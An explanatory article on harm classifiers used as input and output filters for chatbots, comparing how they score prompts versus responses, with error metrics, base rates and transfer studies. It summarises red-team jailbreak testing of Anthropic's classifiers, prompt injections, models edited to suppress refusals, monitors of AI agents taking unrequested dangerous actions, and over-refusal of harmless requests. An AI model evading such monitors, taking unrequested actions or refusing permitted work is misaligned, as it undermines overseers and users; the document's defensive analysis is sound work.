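# Filtering prompts and filtering responses: whether a harm classifier built for one works on the other

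## What do input filters and output filters do?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are AI systems that write text in answer to a user's message. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training is imperfect, so many companies add a classifier, a separate program that labels text as, for example, "safe" or "unsafe". A classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of another model is called a guard model. Most guard models are themselves language models, trained further for this one job.

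A guard model can serve as an input filter or an output filter. An input filter checks the user's message (the prompt) before the main model answers. An output filter checks the main model's answer (the response) and determines whether it may reach the user. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on an output filter from the company Astroware AI, states that most commercial deployments now have guards on both sides. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, notes that some products screen only one side and that a single guard can also score the prompt and the response in one call. Both filters look for the same kinds of harm, but whether one classifier can do both jobs depends on what text each filter receives and what its result means.

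### The path of a message

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a Python process?" The question contains a violent verb but is harmless, because programmers ask it when they want to shut down a running program.

The input filter checks the message first. It receives only the prompt and any earlier conversation that the application passes on, so it can't determine whether the main model would refuse. A flagged prompt is usually blocked, but companies handle the block differently. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for language models, the filter checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on. If any policy flags the prompt, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service discards the model's run and returns a message that the customer set up in advance. The customer pays for the check but not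 for the model. On Microsoft's Azure platform, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the call fails with an error code and the application has to decide what to show the user. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sends an ordinary reply that includes a refusal code and usually names the policy area. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the application can then have another Claude model answer the same request, so the user may never notice the block.

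If a prompt passes the input filter, the main model receives it and may still refuse. An application can tell this refusal from a filter's decision. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusal arrives as normal text, while a classifier's refusal comes with a special code. An output filter judges the model's refusal like any other response.

The output filter has the response to go on and, in most designs, the prompt as well. It can therefore catch harm that was not in the request. Lenin and colleagues mention a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the answer drifts after several paragraphs into how to make a poison. On Bedrock a flagged response gives way to the customer's prepared message, or the service masks personal details such as names and email addresses and delivers the rest. The customer now pays for the model's work too, since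 the model has already done it. Azure withholds the flagged text. Where the application shows text while the model is still writing, Azure sends it piece by piece until the filter detects something and then stops, by which time the user may have read the beginning. (Filters that judge unfinished responses are called streaming filters, and they have problems of their own.)

Input and output filters can record or escalate what they detect instead of blocking it. Bedrock customers can set the filter for prompts, the filter for responses, or both to only record detections, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS recommends this mode for trying out a filter before it affects anyone. Microsoft has a similar option called "annotate". For agents, which are models that can operate other software, Microsoft also offers checks on what the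 agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back. Anthropic has a two-stage system, known as a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute handles most conversations and passes the doubtful ones to a second classifier, where an earlier system might have declined them at once. An application can also let a flagged response finish and then send it for review.

If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The only sign is an error message in the data that accompanies the response, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

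### From text to score to decision

A guard model produces a numerical score, and the filter acts when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator of the service.

Llama Guard, which the technology company Meta published in December 2023, shows how a language model can yield a score. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe an input with four parts:

- guidelines that explain each category of violation;
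- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's;
- the conversation;
- the format in which the guard should answer.

The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line listing the categories. Before writing each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token.

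Other guards skip the writing. GLiGuard, a small open model from Fastino Labs, takes in the whole text at once and computes one number for each possible label. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, turn these numbers into probabilities with a standard formula, the softmax. With the number u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", it is

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

If u is 1.2 and s is −0.8, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. GLiGuard picks the more probable label, so with two labels the threshold is 0.5.

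An operator may prefer a different threshold, or several. In one set-up in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the safety filter Jev sent prompts scoring below 0.3 straight to the main model and blocked those scoring 0.9 or more. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response, and Jev released the response only if it scored below 0.5. The same classifier therefore scored both prompts and responses. A score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for both, so each threshold needs a test on the kind of text it applies to.

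### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 messages pass through a filter and that 40 of them are truly harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the message | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Filter passes the message | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, 48 out of 960, or 5%. Some comparisons instead report specificity, which is the remaining 95%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 30 out of 78, or 38%.

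Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 24 to 1, so a filter with a false positive rate of only 5% flags more harmless messages than harmful ones.

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The filter's F1 in the table is 0.51. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 375 of the harmful messages and 25 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to 94% and F1 to 0.83. An F1 from a balanced benchmark therefore overstates the F1 a filter would achieve on a service where harm is rare.

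Harm is rare in much of the available data. In ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, roughly 7% of the test prompts are toxic. The base rate also depends on whether the filter checks prompts or responses. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, which covered harmful requests and attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, but only 3.66% of the pairs contained a harmful response. The researchers chose the mix of prompts, so neither share is an estimate for ordinary traffic.

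Precision, recall and F1 are each calculated at a single threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds, since the curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores near the base rate, so the same AUPRC can be good on one data set and poor on another. When Mishra and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, only the prompts, its AUPRC for harmful responses was 0.037. In that test set, 3.56% of the pairs were harmful, so the guard did about as well as chance.

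A classifier that performs poorly at one threshold may also be usable at another. On the prompts in Meta's test set, OpenAI's moderation tool had a recall of only 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5, but Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.764. The tool ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful prompts.

Whether false positives or misses matter more depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a clinical tool should accept more false positives to avoid misses, while a consumer chatbot can accept more misses to avoid false positives. False positives also affect what customers pay. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the policy areas where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these include biology but not cybersecurity.

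### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

The label "safe" or "unsafe" can apply to either the prompt or the response in an exchange. Prompt harm means the user asks for something harmful, and response harm means the model wrote something harmful. Refusal is a separate label for whether the model declined the request.

The question about the Python process shows why the third label, refusal, is needed. If a model replies that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence, prompt harm is "no", response harm is "no" and refusal is "yes". If the model explains how to end the program, all three are "no". A guard that reports only harm gives the same verdict on both replies, although the first one failed the user. When a model refuses a request that is actually dangerous, prompt harm is "yes" and response harm is "no".

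Before guards labeled refusals, a tester could try to infer them by counting every harmful response as compliance and every safe one as a refusal. Rao and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 2 on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 64.1 out of 100 for refusals. A list of typical refusal phrases reached 71.0, and the researchers' own guard, trained to detect refusals, reached 92.8.

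The opposite inference, that a refusal is safe, is also risky. One of GLiGuard's decision rules changes the verdict on a response to "safe" whenever the guard detects a refusal. But some responses open with an apology and then give the dangerous procedure, and the rule would let these through if the guard classified the apology as a refusal. Lenin and colleagues label such responses unsafe, and 7% of the responses in their main training set mix refusal and compliance in some way.

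People do not fully agree on these labels either. Three annotators judged each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators agreed least on response harm (0.50), followed by prompt harm (0.55) and refusal (0.72).

### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

Before Llama Guard, developers could use tools made for moderating online content, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that none of these tools distinguished between the risk from a user and the risk from an AI model, although users mostly ask for information and models mostly provide it. To their knowledge, they were the first to treat prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks. Llama Guard handled both tasks with one model, and only the wording of the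 instruction changed. Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for training and testing, with separate labels for the prompts and the responses.

On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, which suggests that one model can classify both about equally well. But the test data came from the same collection as the training data. On public benchmarks, Rao and colleagues later found an average F1 of 74.4 for prompts and 62.4 for responses.

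WildGuard, released in 2024, classifies harm in prompts and in responses, and adds a third task, detecting refusals. Its training set held 48,783 prompts without a response and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. Many of these pairs were matched so that the same prompt appeared once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. WildGuard's average F1 was 86.1 for prompts and 82.4 for responses.

Several guards from 2026 cover both sides. GLiGuard gives all three labels in one pass. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard judges prompts and responses, according to the model descriptions in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step. HaloGuard uses a separate version for each side. Version 1.0 is an input filter, and version 2.0 scores only the response, with the prompt as context. Both versions use the same 46 policies, so a developer can compare their verdicts on the same exchange.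 Operators write the policy for guards such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, and the policy can determine which side the guard judges.

A guard that accepts both kinds of text may be much better at one of them. Zaratiana and colleagues compared seven guards on public benchmarks. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from 2025 that gives all three labels, had the best average F1 for prompts, 89.4, but the second-lowest for responses, 69.3. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese Qwen team, scored 88.7 and 84.1, so the prompt results alone would show almost no difference between the two. Some comparisons contain only prompt results. Artificial Analysis worked on one in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, and left the response blank in every run.

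## Why is a harmful prompt not the same thing as a harmful response?

Comparing harm classifiers on prompts alone measures only how well they recognize harmful requests. Whether a harmful request gets a harmful response depends on the model answering it.

Mishra and colleagues define a prompt label, y_p, which is 1 if the prompt p is malicious and 0 otherwise. This label is fixed before any model answers. They define a second label, y, for the pair (p, m), where m is the model that answers the prompt. This label is 1 if the model's response, r_m, complies with a malicious intent and 0 otherwise. A classifier can estimate y_p from p alone, but it also needs r_m to estimate y.

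In their example, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password, so the prompt's harm label, y_p, is 1. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, so the response's label, y, is 0. Another starts listing steps, so y is 1. A filter that reads only the prompt has to give both exchanges the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

### How often the two labels disagree

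Mishra and colleagues collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs by giving 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used as an AI judge, labeled 1,535 of the responses (3.66%) harmful, although 53% of the prompts were malicious. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06.

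With such unequal base rates, kappa would have been only about 0.065 even if every harmful response had answered a malicious prompt, so a kappa that low does not show that the prompt label is almost useless. The published totals imply that roughly 1,470 to 1,500 of the 1,535 harmful responses answered malicious prompts. Nearly 7% of the responses to malicious prompts were therefore harmful, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% of the responses to benign ones. A malicious prompt was at least 20 times as likely to get a harmful response, but 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe.

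The models also differed from each other: Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the prompts and Gemma 3 27B to 6.2%. In the Llama and Qwen families the larger model was safer, but in the Gemma family the largest model had the highest rate. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 led to a harmful response from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and no other model did. If a company replaces the model behind its input filter, different prompts may therefore lead to harm, even though the filter classifies them the same way as before.

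### How far the result can be trusted

The malicious prompts include both harmful requests and prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model. Two collections of injections supply 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts (84%). An injection might tell a customer-service bot to ignore its job and write a poem, which would go against the operator's instructions but would not be harmful. The other 520 prompts, from a set called AdvBench, are plainly harmful requests. Even if AdvBench prompts had produced all the harmful responses to malicious prompts, about 59% of the responses to AdvBench prompts would still have been safe, so the gap between harmful prompts and harmful responses would still be large.

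The gap also doesn't come from using one AI judge to label the whole corpus. Two annotators checked 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with them on 95.4% and 92.6%, and they agreed with each other on 92.6%. The prompt labels matched the judge on only 62.8% of these pairs, and the two annotators on 61.1% and 57.4%. The 62.8% isn't directly comparable with the 50.46% for the full set, because the audited pairs had a larger share of harmful responses (15.5% by the judge's labels). The number of harmful responses is less certain. The judge marked 163 of the audited responses as harmful and the first annotator 161, but the second annotator marked only 103.

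The judge had to decide whether a response complied with a malicious intent. This wording suits harmful requests, but an innocent request has no malicious intent to comply with, so the study may undercount harmful answers to innocent questions.

The seven models Mishra and colleagues tested are also small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and none is a closed or frontier model. The size of the gap depends heavily on which models write the responses. *TRACE* has a similar share of unsafe prompts, but two of its four models had been edited to suppress refusals, and 45% of the final responses were unsafe. The table compares four data sets that label both prompts and responses.

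| Data set | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 53% | 3.7% | Seven ordinary open models |
| Lenin and colleagues, main training set | 55% | 30% | Ordinary models and models with reduced safety training |
| *TRACE* | 57% | 45% | Two ordinary models and edited versions of both |
| Inan and colleagues | 48% | 53% | A Meta model, with a mix of compliant and refusing answers |

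None of these rows describes a real service, but they show that the share of harmful responses can range from 4% to more than 50% even when the share of harmful prompts is about the same.

### Safe answers to harmful requests, and the reverse

In Meta's data, the last row of the table, harmful responses outnumber harmful prompts by 7,447 to 6,769. At least 678 of the harmful responses must therefore have answered prompts that the annotators considered safe. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, so an input filter would be right to pass it, but the response falls under "criminal planning".

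Far more often, a harmful request gets a safe answer. This is usually a refusal, but Lenin and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to a request for arson techniques by explaining how investigators examine a fire. In their main training set, at least 45% of the responses to harmful prompts were safe, even though some of the models that wrote them had reduced safety training. The researchers therefore label each response by its own content rather than copying the prompt's label.

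Copying the prompt's label to the response would be convenient, because response harm is harder to label. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for 500 items with the majority vote of human annotators, and the two matched on 92% of the items for prompt harm but only 82% for response harm.

### When the speaker changes the meaning

The same text can mean different things depending on whether a user or a model writes it. A user who writes about wanting to die may be in danger and needs help, while a model that tells a user to die is encouraging suicide. Meta's guidelines for Llama Guard prohibit statements that encourage self-harm. They also say that once someone has expressed an intent to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. The same response would be acceptable if the person had only described a bad day at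 work, so a classifier can't apply this rule without the prompt.

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, distinguish the harmfulness of a text from the risk to its author. They cite OpenAI's figure that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. A psychiatrist rated 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on a four-level scale, from a passing mention to an attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.860. But its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, was only 0.395, because it put too many posts in the most severe level. The low score makes sense for a tool built to detect content that breaks a policy. A language model prompted with a psychiatrist's definitions of the levels scored 0.562. The posts are not chatbot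 conversations, and a single psychiatrist labeled all but 20 of them.

The distinction affects what an input filter should do after it flags a message. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI for mental health, calls for flagging suicide risk when there is clear evidence that the user is having thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but not for past self-harm that the user reports managing. It also warns that passive thoughts such as "I wish I were dead" are common in therapy. A general-purpose filter that blocked such messages would turn away people who were asking for help.

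### Three changes between the input and the output

When a classifier meets different data in use than in training, machine learning researchers call the difference distribution shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three types. With x for the text, y for the label and P for probability, they are:

- **Covariate shift:** the texts change, so P(x) is different, but a given text keeps its label, so P(y | x) stays the same.
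- **Prior probability shift:** the base rate P(y) changes, but harmful texts still look like the old harmful texts and harmless ones like the old harmless ones, so P(x | y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) changes, so the same text can get a different label, while P(x) stays the same.

Moving a classifier from prompts to responses can cause all three changes at once. Each change is defined with something held constant, so the definitions fit this case only roughly, but they are still useful because each change needs a different remedy.

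#### Different text

A prompt may be a single question, while a response may run to many paragraphs with caveats, instructions and warnings. Only responses can be refusals, which make up about a fifth of the main training set of Lenin and colleagues. According to their report, harmful and harmless responses on a sensitive subject often share the same vocabulary and differ in how specific and usable the details are. If a classifier was trained on questions, its training included few examples of that difference. If these differences in the text were the only change, retraining the classifier on responses labeled under the old definition of harm would be enough.

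#### A different base rate

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and suppose that both stay the same in the new position. With b for the base rate, its precision is

precision = 0.90 × b / (0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)).

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all responses are harmful, its precision is about 95%. If 3.66% are harmful, as in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, its precision is about 41%. Out of 10,000 responses, it would flag 329 of the 366 harmful ones and 482 of the 9,634 harmless ones. Restoring the original precision would require lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 0.19%.

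The scores change their meaning too. Suppose that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm when half of all items are harmful. The odds of harm are then 9 to 1. At the new base rate, the odds for the same score are

9 × (0.0366 / 0.9634) = 0.34,

which is a chance of about 25%. If only the base rate has changed, an operator who knows both rates can correct for it with this calculation and choose a new threshold, without retraining the classifier.

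Harm is far more common in many test sets. In the six English response benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used, the share of unsafe responses ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%. The classifier in this example would have a precision of 78% at the lowest share and 96% at the highest.

Guards for Polish show a similar effect on real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports precision on prompts from real users: 77.65% for its own guard, 31.55% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 13.62% for Llama Guard 3 and 11.36% for a small Qwen3Guard model. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, compares guards on test sets where 43.7% or 100% of the items are harmful, and guards that flag a lot of text do well on them. The Bielik guard flagged only 2.83% of prompts in the real traffic, from which *Baszta* infers that a few percent were harmful. *Baszta* concludes that both sets of results are correct for their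 own traffic and that neither ranking applies to the other.

The base rate probably explains only part of the low precision. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard cover categories that the Polish guards lack, such as elections and intellectual property, and *Baszta* notes that this may add to their apparent false positives. *Bielik Guard* judged each guard by that guard's own categories and still attributes the low precision mainly to poor calibration on Polish text.

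The Polish case also limits what we can conclude from the 50% and 3.66% figures. Harmful prompts were rare in that traffic too, so in a real service both prompts and responses may rarely be harmful. How much rarer harmful responses are depends on how often the model refuses and on what an input filter has already removed.

#### A different meaning of the label

If a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks whether to call the police, the prompt is harmless. But if a model writes the same letter for someone who wants to send it, the response is harmful. The prompt label depends on what the user wants, while the response label depends on what the model has provided.

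*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which is about software that tracks what students know, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to. A classifier learns P(y | x), and that is what has changed. Neither a new threshold nor more examples with the old labels can fix this, so someone has to label responses under the new definition.

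### Moving the judgment from the request to the answer

OpenAI made a similar change in how it trains the main model. Its earlier models learned to comply with a request or refuse it, depending mostly on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. The model o3 received two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

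The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. In the first stage the model learns from examples to choose among answering directly, giving only general information that stays within the policy, and declining with a reason and alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes responses and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the systems that assign them take both the prompt and the response as input. A seriously unsafe answer gets 0 for safety, which makes its combined score 0 however helpful it is. In a hypothetical example, a bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a combined score of 0.1, while a safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 would get 0.6. The scoring therefore rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can.

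OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to judge mainly the response instead of the prompt. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse a prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about the methods of car thieves with a broad overview of well-known tactics. The one exception is that if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows.

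Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using an AI to grade four responses per prompt. They ran a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3, which had the old training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so these gains can't all be attributed to the new method. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline for malicious requests about illicit behavior. Helpfulness improved more clearly. On malicious prompts, the new version's safe responses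 scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, because it offered warnings, alternatives and permitted information where the old version just refused. An input filter that blocked all malicious prompts would block these answers too.

The unsafe responses also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

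Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe and 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the old model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

Later work has kept the focus on the answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates a response. The model still refuses, but the refusal is more useful because it includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

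## Does a classifier trained for one position work in the other?

If harm depends on the model's answer, a company with a good prompt filter might want to use it on responses instead of building a second classifier. Researchers have tested prompt classifiers on responses and response classifiers on prompts. Some did little better than chance in the new position, while one did at least as well as the two classifiers it replaced.

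### Adding the response

Mishra and colleagues ran the most direct test, on the 6,998 prompt-response pairs in their test set. They had five classifiers predict whether each response was harmful, first from the prompt alone and then from the prompt and response together. Prompt-Guard-2 and a model from the company ProtectAI detect prompt injections, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard classify both prompts and responses, and LAYA is a small decision model. The researchers tested each classifier as released and again after fine-tuning it on their own pairs. The table gives the AUPRC, which would be about 0.036 for random guessing.

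| Classifier | Off the shelf, prompt only | Off the shelf, with response | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

When the classifiers were used off the shelf, adding the response to the prompt barely helped ProtectAI's detector and helped Prompt-Guard-2 and LAYA only a little. It helped Llama Guard 3 a lot and WildGuard even more. Based on the published precision and recall, WildGuard flagged about 3,500 pairs from the prompt alone and caught 209 of the 249 harmful ones. With the response, it flagged about 365 pairs and still caught 183 harmful ones. ProtectAI's detector flagged about 2,200 pairs without the response,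 185 of them harmful, and about 1,860 with it, 153 of them harmful.

So few malicious prompts got harmful responses that even a classifier that labeled every prompt correctly would have an AUPRC of only about 0.06 in the first column. The low scores there therefore don't mean that these classifiers are bad at recognizing malicious prompts. Prompt-Guard-2 scored well above 0.06, so it must have given higher scores to the malicious prompts that models tended to answer, though the study doesn't explain why.

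Fine-tuning on 29,710 pairs with response labels raised the score of ProtectAI's detector from 0.076 to 0.683, about the same as WildGuard's 0.685. The detector had scored poorly because it was originally trained on different text with a different label, not because its design prevented it from judging responses. The improvement might be smaller on other data, because the training and test pairs came from the same sources and models.

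### Taking the response away

Mishra and colleagues also tested the opposite move by withholding the response from the fine-tuned classifiers. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC fell from 0.885, the best of the five, to 0.052, the worst. The other four scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the response and between 0.38 and 0.51 without it. Even with a threshold chosen for prompts alone, more than half of the exchanges these four flagged were safe.

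The four classifiers still did far better than the 0.06 that correct prompt labels alone would give. They had apparently learned which malicious prompts tend to get harmful answers from these seven models.

The researchers suggest that Llama Guard's performance fell so far because Meta built it to read both the prompt and the response, so it relies more on the response. But WildGuard also reads both, and it kept an AUPRC of 0.379. The training also made up for the shortage of harmful examples in different ways, giving more weight to errors on harmful pairs for Llama Guard and repeating harmful pairs more often for WildGuard. The experiment can't show which difference between the guards mattered.

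Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifier on prompts alone, and they acknowledge that such a classifier might do better. They also scored every verdict against the response label, whereas an input filter usually has to predict the prompt label. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a classifier loses part of its usual input, but not how well an output filter would recognize harmful requests.

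An older experiment comes closer to that. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) turned three chat models into guards by adding a small set of trainable weights to each. They trained one version of each guard on ToxicChat's prompt-response pairs and another on a set of 1,680 OpenAI prompts without responses. They then tested each version on the other's test set.

The guards trained on pairs did almost as well on the bare prompts as guards trained on those prompts, with an AUPRC of 0.79 to 0.81 compared with 0.82 to 0.83. Guards trained on bare prompts did badly on ToxicChat's pairs, scoring between 0.19 and 0.39, while guards trained on ToxicChat scored 0.88 to 0.91. Their scores also varied between training runs, by as much as 0.30 across three runs of the guard based on Llama 3.

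These results are weak evidence that a guard can move from pairs to prompts but not back, because ToxicChat's label describes the user's message, which is why Rao and colleagues use it as a prompt benchmark. The response was extra input that the guards did not have to judge. The two data sets also differ in other ways. Elesedy and colleagues point out that some ToxicChat users were trying to get around the model's safety training, and that ToxicChat may contain kinds of harm that OpenAI's set lacks. The drop from 0.90 to 0.39 therefore shows the risk of using a guard on unfamiliar data in general, and the change of position may explain only part of it.

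### An input classifier that Anthropic reused unchanged

Anthropic had better results using an input classifier to judge responses as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had an input classifier, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller output classifier that read the response without the prompt. The researchers replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then, as the model writes, judges the response in light of the prompt. Their standard input classifiers turned out to be effective exchange classifiers, so they used one without further training.

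Human testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. The testers found 13 vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in about 226,000 attempts against the reused classifier (0.0089 per thousand). Four of the methods used against the old pair worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method did so against the reused classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

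The reused classifier did not achieve this by refusing more. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the new system refused 0.038% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the old one.

Even so, the difference in vulnerabilities could be luck. If the two systems were equally strong and each discovery was independent of the others, the testers would have found two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the new system about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old one and Claude Opus 4 in the new one. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The new system also used a larger model to check the output.

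The input classifier seems to have done about as well in its new position as the two classifiers it replaced, and possibly better. Cunningham and colleagues do not compare it with a classifier trained specifically on exchanges, or test it on responses without their prompts.

### From a user's request to an AI's actions

A classifier trained to judge the user can also be used to judge what an AI agent does. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family on 50,000 synthetic conversations to classify whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack or similar harm. They then gave the trained models transcripts of AI agents at work and asked instead whether the agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested.

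Training on the users' requests gave 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have given. Requests about chemical harm helped less, as did film reviews, which the researchers included as an unrelated task. The requests about cyberattacks helped even when the training data also included real agent transcripts, and performance was still rising at 14 requests per transcript.

This helps anyone with many labeled prompts and few labeled outputs, but Martin and Roger also found a failure they call "sticking". After training a model to detect harmful requests, they showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes when the request was harmful, although it had answered this question correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed the problem.

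Sticking did not appear with the agent transcripts, which look very different from the training conversations. It might appear when a company reuses an input filter on whole exchanges, because the harmful request is still there in the same form as in training, and only what the classifier is supposed to judge has changed. Martin and Roger did not test this case.

Some guards that cover both prompts and responses fail on logs of an agent's actions. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on ATBench, a set of such logs. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3 out of 100, and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard had 8.3. AgentDoG, which was trained for this kind of log, reached 71.1. PolicyGuard, which is specialized for detecting violations of written policies, scored 87.6 on its own benchmark but only 7.1 on ATBench.

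To fix this, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public data sets and presented each in several forms. Two were the original prompt and response. A language model also rewrote each case as a longer conversation, as the log of one agent and as the log of several agents. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on these examples. Ordinary training raised its F1 on ATBench from 9.8 to 46.7. The full method reached 66.4 by adding two terms to the training objective. One rewards the model for representing different forms of the same case similarly, and the other penalizes misplaced confidence.

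After training on the logs, the guard still classified prompts and responses about as well as before. Its F1 changed by about one point at most on four prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks. The logs were synthetic, so real agents may be harder to judge.

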